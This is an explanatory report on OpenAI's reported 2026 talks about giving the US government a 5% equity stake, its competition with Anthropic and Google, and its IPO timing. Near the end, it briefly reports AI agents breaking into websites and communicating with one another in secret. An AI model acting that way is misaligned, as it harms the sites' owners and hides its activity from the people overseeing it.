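# OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the US government: the commercial motives

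## What did OpenAI offer the US government?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2026, according to press reports, it discussed with President Donald Trump's administration giving the US government a 5% equity stake. That share of the company's ownership, and so of its future value, was worth about $42.6 billion on paper. OpenAI wanted other American AI developers to give up 5% too, and the shares to go into a fund that would pay ordinary citizens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly argued that this was the best way to share the gains from AI with the public.

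Many observers looked for a commercial reason. OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and was competing with Google and with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The government that would receive the shares was also deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful systems. Any judgement about motive depends on what OpenAI proposed, and much of the information about the proposal comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

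### The Financial Times report

The 5% figure became public on 2 July 2026, when the *Financial Times* (*FT*, 2026) reported that OpenAI "has discussed giving a 5 per cent stake to the US government". The newspaper described the company as trying to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest in it. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks. OpenAI declined to comment. Reuters, in a story carried by CTV News, said it could not immediately verify the report and that the White House did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

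According to the same report, Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Citing that report, Tom's Hardware wrote in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* that the discussions were conceptual and at an early stage, and that a deal might need an act of Congress.

"Offer" is a loose word for what the *FT* reported, which was that OpenAI had "discussed" a stake. Some headlines went further, including the Irish Times's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). None of these outlets reported a written offer, agreed terms or a timetable. A person familiar with the matter called the conversations "very preliminary", according to Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*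 (2026).

OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web, so the government would pay nothing for them. Intel, by contrast, received public money for the best-known stake the Trump administration had already taken. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker by converting grants under the CHIPS Act (a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories) into shares at $20.47 each, as Tom's Hardware noted. Because OpenAI would get no public money for its shares, people immediately asked what it hoped to get instead.

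The plan also depended on companies that OpenAI did not control. The *FT* reported that other US developers would hand over a similar stake, but that it was not clear whether they would be willing. Press accounts named Google, Meta and Anthropic as possible participants, though none had indicated that it would take part. It remains unclear whether OpenAI would have given up its own 5% if the others had refused. A gift by OpenAI alone would have cost its shareholders money but not its rivals' shareholders, while a common 5% would have worked more like an industry-wide levy that OpenAI had volunteered on behalf of all.

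OpenAI's last funding round, in March 2026, valued the whole company at $852 billion, based on the price investors paid for its shares. At that valuation, a 5% stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. The government would have received shares rather than cash, so the value of its stake would have changed with the value of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI hoped an IPO would raise its valuation to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth $50 billion. If the valuation had instead fallen by a quarter from $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $32 billion.

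### The public wealth fund

OpenAI had already publicly suggested a fund for citizens in its policy paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First", released on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes proposals ranging from faster expansion of the electricity grid to job benefits that follow workers between employers. One of the twenty is a Public Wealth Fund, defined as a national investment fund through which all citizens share directly in AI-driven growth. On the paper's web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine or challenge them.

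Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, reproduces OpenAI's full paragraph on the fund in his essay *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. It could buy a range of long-term assets, both in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify where the first money would come from, writing only that government and the industry should jointly work out "how to best seed the Fund".

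So the April paragraph contains no reference to donated shares or a percentage. The Next Web described the paper as a proposal to pool equity donations from AI companies, but that detail comes from later reports. OpenAI publicly proposed a fund, and leaks from private talks later revealed the idea of filling it with 5% of each company's shares.

Altman had earlier proposed filling such a fund through a compulsory transfer, larger than the 5% gift planned in July 2026. As Gardels recalls, the most highly valued companies would pay an annual tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. Two years of that tax would transfer roughly as much of OpenAI as the entire gift, and the transfers would continue after that.

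OpenAI executives reportedly looked to the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. CTV News described it as a state-owned corporation that began with oil revenue, pays residents an annual dividend and helps fund the state's budget. In a national version, AI companies would transfer 5% of their equity to a fund, which would hold the shares for the public and pay households from whatever the shares earned. Citizens would receive payments but have no shares to sell and no vote at company meetings.

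The comparison with Alaska is imperfect because oil revenue arrives as cash, while OpenAI would contribute shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. A company losing that much has no profits to distribute, so a fund that held only OpenAI shares would have to sell some to pay households, or wait, perhaps for years. Profitable companies such as Google would have made early payments easier, which is one practical reason for wanting them to take part.

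The amounts per person would also have been small at first. The whole holding, worth $42.6 billion, comes to about $125 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would receive about $6 annually. Larger payments would have required OpenAI's value to rise steeply or the other companies to take part.

Members of the administration disagreed about who should hold the shares. In *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, an article for the news site Semafor, Mueller (2026) reported that Bessent wanted to use AI equity to seed Trump Accounts, the tax-favoured investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Altman had first imagined a hybrid of Trump Accounts and the Alaskan model. The choice affects who gains, because accounts in children's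 names would give particular families an asset of their own, while a state fund would keep the assets with the government and let politicians set the size of each payment.

Nobody had settled what power the shares would carry either. Since a 2025 reorganisation, a nonprofit foundation has owned 26% of OpenAI and kept legal control of the business. The open questions listed by The Next Web included what voting rights a government stake would carry and whether the foundation's control would need to be renegotiated. A small stake can bring considerable influence if the terms allow it. Deutscher noted that the government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto the closure of production sites. It was unclear whether officials would want anything similar from AI companies.

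### From the first pitch to the July report

Altman first put the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to two unnamed people cited in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the NOTUS story that first disclosed the talks. The timing fits the politics of the period, since the White House issued an order on a US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Next Web puts Altman's first approach in early 2026, but the evidence for 2025 is much better, because the same article says the idea had been under discussion for more than a year, and Deutscher cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that also places it more than a year back. The idea is therefore older than OpenAI's IPO filing of June 2026, so the filing cannot by itself explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why OpenAI pressed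 it when it did.

On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Altman met him that week. He told Sanders that he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50%, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

On 4 June, NOTUS reported, citing three people, that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with major AI companies about government shareholdings. The discussions centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, and one possible use for the returns was a dividend to every American household. The same people cautioned that the legal mechanism was unclear and that the deal might never happen. When NOTUS asked for comment, an OpenAI spokeswoman pointed to the April paper and neither confirmed nor denied the talks.

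Trump discussed the idea on the record the next day with reporters aboard Air Force One. He described an arrangement that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", Axios reported in *Trump* (2026), and said it "would be a beautiful thing". He spoke of concepts in which the public would receive "pieces" of the companies, and he expected people to like AI better as a result, but he promised only to "look into that". His remarks confirm that he was considering a public share in AI companies, but he gave no percentage and did not describe any particular offer from OpenAI. Axios also reported that advocates of the idea within the industry had discussed stakes between 1% and 5%, far below the half that Sanders wanted.

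Trump said of the AI companies that day, "I have spoken to all of them," according to the fuller quotation in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, but this is doubtful. Four people told the Washington Examiner, in *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026), that the claim had surprised some of the leading companies, which had taken part in no such conversations. A person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government denied that the company had discussed equity at all, and NOTUS had heard the same. One source guessed that Trump had spoken to a single executive, and several believed it was Altman. Some of these people worked in the AI industry and may have had reasons to portray the plan as OpenAI's alone, but their account is consistent with the fact that no other company has emerged as a sponsor.

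Trump had also promised a White House meeting on the subject, but by 9 June nobody had scheduled one. He then told reporters that he would gather "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly" to discuss what the industry might give back to the public. On 17 June Mueller reported that the meeting had not taken place and that the administration had made no decision. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the idea the week before. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, including those that had praised the plan, would make a real effort to carry it out.

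The story was already a month old when the July report added the 5% figure, the proposal that every leading US developer give the same share, and the Alaskan model. All three details come from unnamed sources. OpenAI has said publicly that it favours a public wealth fund, and Altman had told Axios that he was interested in one. Trump has confirmed that he was exploring a public stake, and Vice President JD Vance has said that the president prefers equity to cash payouts.

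Several newsrooms independently established that Altman had lobbied for a government stake. Lichtenberg notes that after NOTUS broke the story, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times both confirmed his private approaches to officials. The evidence for the exact size of the stake is weaker because it comes only from two people who spoke to the *FT*. The figure is credible, since it is at the top of the range that industry advocates had discussed by June and OpenAI chose not to dispute it, but it came from an early conversation and could have changed in later ones.

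### What became of the talks

No agreement between OpenAI and the government had become public by early December 2026, and no reports had emerged that the talks continued after July. Neither side appears to have said publicly that the talks had ended.

A completed deal would almost certainly have become public within five months. If it needed an act of Congress, the vote would have been public, and OpenAI would have had to disclose a new shareholder of that size in any IPO prospectus. It is harder to rule out that talks are continuing privately, because Altman had been raising the idea with officials for over a year before NOTUS published the first press report of those conversations.

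## Was OpenAI losing ground to Google and Anthropic?

The headline of Fortune's morning newsletter of 2 July 2026, *Sam Altman seeks new world order for AI* (Edwards, 2026), continued "as OpenAI slowly loses ground to Google and Anthropic". Read alongside that day's news of the 5% stake, the headline seems to suggest that OpenAI made the offer because it was in commercial trouble and wanted political support in Washington.

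Edwards did not make that argument. The "new world order" is Altman's proposal for international AI standards, which he set out in an *FT* op-ed. Edwards summarises the op-ed in his lead item, then links to three stories in other publications, including the *FT*'s report on the stake, for which he gives only the headline. The figures on competition come later, in a separate item about ChatGPT losing its audience to Gemini (Google's chatbot) and Claude. He does not mention the stake there.

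The newsletter is therefore no evidence that competition caused the offer. It does claim that Anthropic had more revenue and more business subscribers than OpenAI, and that ChatGPT no longer received most of the visits to AI websites. Later disclosures broadly support the revenue claim, and payment data support the subscriber claim within a limited sample. The claim about visits is true, but website visits are weak evidence of how many people use ChatGPT. By November OpenAI was growing much faster than it had been in July.

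### Altman's proposal for an international forum

Altman's op-ed appeared on 1 July, the day before the *FT* reported on the stake. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a US-led body that would agree on standards for advanced AI and provide impartial analysis of the models' capabilities and risks. It would make the technology available to countries and companies that joined and followed the rules. Its members might include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman also wanted the forum to act as a check on AI developers, including OpenAI, and guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

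Altman drew on the examples of aviation safety rules, global financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has monitored civilian nuclear energy since 1957. In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduced, he wrote that AI labs develop the technology but that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

The companies' proposal is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can visit an aircraft factory or a uranium enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE noted, but developers train AI models inside data centres where outsiders see very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for something closer to the US aviation regulator, which imposes detailed requirements. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, recommended that governments accept the proposal only with changes,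 including a role for civil society and results that governments could enforce.

Altman held versions of this view well before Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue. He called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" on AI in an interview with Axios (2024). Earlier in 2026, he said at a summit in India that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI policy, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. He raised the forum with heads of government at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, two weeks before the op-ed.

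The proposal still had a commercial side. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who hoped the standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models the week before. An American developer that sells abroad has an interest in rules that preserve its foreign customers' access. OpenAI's 15 July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), presented American safety laws as groundwork for the same kind of US-led framework.

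But Anthropic and Google would have gained as much from that access as OpenAI. Their leaders attended the same G7 lunch, and Anthropic had previously backed the idea of an international watchdog. By late July, The Information (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as enemies who had quietly joined forces in Washington over federal regulation of advanced models. The forum looks more like a policy that suited the leading US developers as a group than an attempt by OpenAI to recover lost customers. OpenAI may have gained some prestige as the forum's sponsor, since Altman sat beside Trump at the lunch and, according to an OpenAI official, was the first chief executive to speak.

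### Revenue

Edwards put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion to $33 billion "in its most recent disclosure", and Anthropic's at $47 billion in May. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a full year, so it can be far higher than what a growing company earned over the previous twelve months. When sales are growing quickly, comparing figures taken a few months apart can be misleading. Both companies supplied their own numbers, and OpenAI's was a wide range.

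Actual sales figures from November make a better test. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, up 46.7% on the previous quarter, according to the stock market prospectus that 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, cites. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave $10 billion for the same quarter, up nearly 50%, as 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, reports. 杨 also gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, $16.3 billion, and OpenAI's growth in the second quarter, 18%. Working backwards from these numbers gives approximate sales for each quarter of 2026:

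| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September | $10 billion | $17 billion |

Second-quarter sales multiplied by four come to about $27 billion for OpenAI and $46 billion for Anthropic, so the newsletter's figures were sound. The table also shows that OpenAI still had higher revenue than Anthropic at the start of 2026 and lost that lead in the second quarter, which ended two days before the *FT* reported on the stake. OpenAI's own sales rose throughout, so it was losing ground only in comparison with Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in three months.

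After that, the two companies grew at almost the same rate. Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters, although the gap widened from roughly $5 billion to $7 billion.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue in different ways, according to 金融界's *季度首破100亿美元，同比增近两倍* (2026) and IT之家's *消息称OpenAI今年Q3营收首次达百亿美元，环比大增近50%* (2026). Neither article explains how the methods differ. One likely difference is how the companies count sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer might record the full $100 (gross revenue) or only the $80 it receives (net revenue).

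That choice would matter more for the company that sells more through partners, and Anthropic has sold through them successfully. Friar said she had learned from Anthropic's results how powerful such distribution deals are, and that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud business had held OpenAI back from making them.

However, accounting alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have to be cut by about 41% to match OpenAI's $10 billion. Even if Anthropic sold everything through partners, they would have to keep about two-fifths of each sale to account for that difference. The May figures are less conclusive. If OpenAI's true rate was $33 billion, the top of its range, a 30% cut to Anthropic's figure would have erased its lead.

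### Business customers

The newsletter's second claim came from Adrian Cox of the Deutsche Bank Research Institute, who wrote that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business subscriptions in May. His source was Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software and tracks which AI developers its clients pay. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) was published in May, but it reported a change that happened in April, when 34.4% of Ramp's clients paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) noted that investors watch this measure closely ahead of an IPO because businesses typically bring in more revenue than consumers.

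Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays anything for a product during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), so a firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions. The April sample covered more than 50,000 American businesses that used Ramp, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). It excludes foreign companies and employees who use free accounts.

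Among Ramp clients that paid either OpenAI or Anthropic, 52% paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), so Anthropic's gain did not mean that customers had deserted OpenAI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warned in the May release against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader. Claude users had recently faced outages and usage limits, and costs were rising. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply, and customers could switch with almost no effort or expense.

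In Ramp's data, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from two points in May to nearly four in August. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI in May, and 方's *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (2026) gives 43.5% and 39.7% in August. These figures are so far above April's that Ramp had probably changed its sample or its method, so they can be compared with each other but not with April's.

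Begeek nevertheless described OpenAI as catching up, as did *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026). One measure of spending supports them. According to 方, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of the AI model spending in Ramp's data, against 11.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5. This compares only one model from each company, and both sell several.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates how much companies spend with each AI developer through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API lets a company's software send work to an AI model, and the company pays by usage. Menlo estimated in *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) that Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in July 2025, eleven months before the *FT* reported on the stake. Its later estimates appear in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic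 and Clifford, 2025) and in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).

| Menlo's estimate of business API market share | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% at the end of 2023, so its large drop among business customers came before mid-2025. Since then, OpenAI's share has risen slightly, Anthropic's has risen far more, and Google's has fallen by more than half. By these estimates, OpenAI was falling further behind Anthropic in 2026 but pulling away from Google, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from the Fortune headline.

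Google's figure may understate how much business AI it sells. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, points out that Google includes much of its business AI in its office software and cloud contracts, where it doesn't show up as API spending.

Menlo also has money at stake, because it invests in Anthropic. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI disputed the late-2025 estimates on that ground and said more than a million business customers used its tools. Menlo's website now has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its IPO, "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that the 2026 estimates draw on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers by the polling firm Morning Consult.

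Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reached a very different result. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on AI models at about 56%. The firm has invested in OpenAI, so its interest is the opposite of Menlo's. It surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, who expected OpenAI to keep 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google on 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The survey covered the period up to December 2025, before Anthropic's revenue took off, and that forecast now looks badly wrong.

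OpenAI does better in surveys that count users instead of money. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reported that, of 162 companies that had named a main platform for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. But Google led in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), where 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini in production and 41% used OpenAI. The Google figure includes customers of its general cloud service, so it overstates demand for Gemini.

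The companies' own revenue is the best way to choose between the surveys, and it shows that Anthropic leads in sales to businesses, whatever the exact shares. According to Friar, half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, came from businesses. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in total, and it sells mainly to businesses. Even if a quarter of that came from individual subscribers, Anthropic earned two and a half times as much from businesses as OpenAI did.

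### Consumers

ChatGPT still leads among ordinary users, where its main challenger is Google. The newsletter's third claim was that ChatGPT's share of monthly visits to generative AI services had fallen below half for the first time in May. The figure came from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. It doesn't include use of phone apps or AI answers read inside Google Search. It also counts visits rather than people, so one frequent user can outweigh several occasional ones.

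Gemini had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's traffic in November 2025, with 1.35 billion visits to ChatGPT's 5.84 billion, according to preliminary Similarweb data reported by Kahn and colleagues. But Google was gaining, as Gemini's visits had risen 14.3% in a month while ChatGPT's had fallen.

User numbers are a better measure of each product's reach. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025 and 1.2 billion by October 2026. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025 and had passed a billion by August 2026, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). Both audiences grew by about half, so Google barely narrowed the gap in proportional terms.

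The raw numbers also make the two products' audiences look closer in size than they are, because OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT in a week and Google counts people who use Gemini in a month. Someone who opens an app once a month counts toward every monthly total but is missing from most weekly ones. On a monthly count, ChatGPT's audience would be larger than 1.2 billion.

ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users this summer, seven months later than OpenAI had originally planned, according to The Information. It then added about 200 million free users and 22 million paying ones between July and September, 孙 reports.

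Google can put Gemini in front of people who never went looking for a chatbot, because it has nine products with more than a billion users each, including Gmail, Chrome and YouTube. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make Gemini entirely free, which "could kill the consumer subscription business for OpenAI". Pejic thinks ChatGPT's lead among consumers is "shrinking dramatically" and cites Google's control of search, smartphones and its own AI chips. User numbers do not show a dramatic fall so far, though website visits tend to support his view.

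OpenAI earns less from ChatGPT's audience than Anthropic earns from a smaller one. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to 孙. Consumers brought in about half of OpenAI's $10 billion in third-quarter revenue, or roughly $4 per weekly user. Advertising adds to this, at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

### From "code red" to recovery

OpenAI's managers had recognised the danger months before the *FT* reported on the stake. In December 2025 Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red", an eight-week period in which staff would concentrate on ChatGPT and its underlying models. He warned them of "rough vibes" and economic headwinds. Google had just released Gemini 3, which impressed influential users with its writing and coding, and a popular image generator, Nano Banana Pro. To free up resources, OpenAI postponed advertising, online shopping features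 and some work on agents, according to Kahn and colleagues. Several of these were meant to bring in new revenue.

OpenAI was also worried about Anthropic. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told employees that the company had to "nail productivity" and catch up in areas that competitors such as Anthropic dominated. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that she too called the situation a "code red". Managers reviewed OpenAI's projects and decided to put more resources into Codex, which they could sell to businesses. In March OpenAI moved computing power from Sora, its video app, to Codex. It later wound down Sora, along with a partnership with Disney and its Atlas web browser.

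Altman described these problems publicly in August, in interviews with TIME magazine for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he said, as quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). He named two areas, product direction and pretraining, in which OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. According to 爱范儿's Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI's own explanation is that ChatGPT grew so quickly that the company neglected programmers and business customers. Its models did well in rankings but did not become products that people found good enough.

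The admission is credible because an executive preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate his company's failures. It also helped OpenAI present itself as recovering from a setback, since the company had already chosen its remedy and was about to launch a new model, Astra. The revenue figures in the same article depend less on how OpenAI wanted to present itself. *OpenAI's Reset* (eWeek, 2026) reports that TIME put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Both figures agree with the sales that the companies later reported for that quarter.

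The change of direction soon affected sales. OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth rose from about 18% in the spring to nearly 50% in the summer, while Anthropic's slowed from more than 140% to 47%. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter and its consumer revenue rose by 20%, according to Friar. If each made up half of the total by September, businesses supplied about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for newer models and business products.

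The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentioned "aggressive price cuts". Lower prices can win customers without making them profitable, and OpenAI's losses still exceeded its revenue. But the recovery in sales was large. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion, according to IT之家, more than Anthropic had announced in May.

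These dates only partly support the idea that competition motivated the offer. Altman reportedly first proposed the stake to Trump in early 2025, when OpenAI was far ahead. Even in the third quarter of that year, OpenAI's revenue was between $3 billion and $4 billion, while Anthropic's growth figures imply revenue of only about $2.5 billion for the first nine months. Fear of Anthropic's revenue is therefore very unlikely to have inspired the original idea. It is a more plausible reason for urgency in June and July 2026, just after Anthropic had pulled well ahead.

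The gift also seems unlikely to have won customers back. A programmer who prefers Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would not switch to OpenAI's Codex just because the government owned part of OpenAI, and under OpenAI's plan the government would have owned just as much of Anthropic and Google. If the stake was meant to help OpenAI compete, it would have had to do so indirectly, through investors or the officials who regulate AI.

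## Where did OpenAI's plan to go public stand?

When the *FT* reported on the 5% stake on 2 July 2026, OpenAI had sent US regulators a draft prospectus for its IPO but had not chosen a date. The week before, other news organisations had reported that it might wait until 2027. Some July stories still suggested that a listing was close. OpenAI later ruled out listing in 2026, and by early December it had neither published a prospectus nor set a date.

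### The confidential filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The company does this on form S-1, which contains its accounts, a description of its business and the main risks to investors. RTTNews explained in its report on OpenAI that a confidential S-1 is a draft submitted privately. SEC staff read the draft and ask for corrections while it is hidden from competitors and the public.

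A company that files confidentially can still revise the draft, wait for better markets or drop the plan. Companies usually list six months to a year after filing, and some never do, according to *OpenAI Files Confidential IPO Paperwork With the SEC*. For OpenAI, that would mean a listing between December 2026 and June 2027, so early 2027 would not be unusually late.

OpenAI announced its filing on 8 June in a short statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It had not decided on timing, and "it may be a while" because it wanted to do some things that would probably be easier as a private company. OpenAI did not specify them. The filing gave it "the option to go public sooner" if that turned out to be best.

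The statement relied on Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned share sale in limited terms without the announcement legally counting as an offer. US law restricts how companies promote themselves before an IPO, which may be one reason OpenAI declined in July to comment on the government stake. It can't be the whole reason, since OpenAI's executives gave long interviews about the business that summer.

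In October 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value it at $1 trillion, and that it might file in the second half of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025). A spokesperson responded that "an IPO is not our focus". OpenAI filed slightly earlier than Reuters had expected, a week after Anthropic. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) reported that the company was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a possible listing.

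In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2026), Friar, the finance chief, gave two reasons for wanting to be ready to go public. The first was money, because public markets are, she said, "much bigger than the private markets". The second was reputation. She described going public as a "credentializing moment", after which the SEC supervises a company and outsiders check its balance sheet.

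### A $1 trillion target and no date

In June, OpenAI was one of three AI developers preparing to go public. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was preparing an IPO at about $1.8 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). A listing at $1 trillion would have raised OpenAI's valuation by 17% and put it just above Anthropic's latest valuation.

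SpaceX listed first and raised $85 billion. Its shares jumped, then fell quickly. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027 and that SpaceX's IPO was a top consideration. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was considering 2027. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). The company had not yet held the meetings with potential investors that come before an IPO.

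SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is one of OpenAI's largest backers. Its shares fell by as much as 13% in a day on this news, because its shareholders had bet that OpenAI would list soon. Altman could wait for a better price, but some investors were less willing to wait.

In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first. On 11 September Altman told Fortune, when discussing the timing, "I would say not 2026."

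Altman cited safety when he said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". AI agents had recently broken into websites and communicated with one another in secret. He added that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, such as pausing work on a new model. That is a reasonable argument for staying private, since public shareholders could press the company to release products sooner.

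But safety cannot be the original reason for the delay. OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 since June, when the press accounts were about SpaceX's shares and the $1 trillion target. Friar had also named 2027 three weeks before Altman's interview, and said an earlier date would depend on growth. The September incidents may have strengthened an existing decision. Altman also said OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, although that month it began seeking another $30 billion from private investors, the *FT* later reported.

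### How July reports linked the stake to the IPO

Many accounts of the *FT* story mentioned both the stake and the IPO, but they connected them in different ways. In *OpenAI in talks to hand Trump's White House a $43bn stake*, Young (2026) wrote for the British magazine Business Matters that OpenAI was considering the gift as Altman "moves to shore up relations with Donald Trump ahead of" the company's stock market debut. This wording suggests that Altman wanted the president's goodwill because a listing was coming.

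Young credited the *FT* with the news of the talks but gave no source for that purpose, so it is best read as his inference. His fuller explanation of the plan was instead that giving the public an interest in AI's success could soften anger about lost jobs and data centres. He did not argue that it would help to sell shares, but he did point out that a $1 trillion IPO would give the government an immediate paper gain, which might appeal to a president who had boasted about the profit on Intel.

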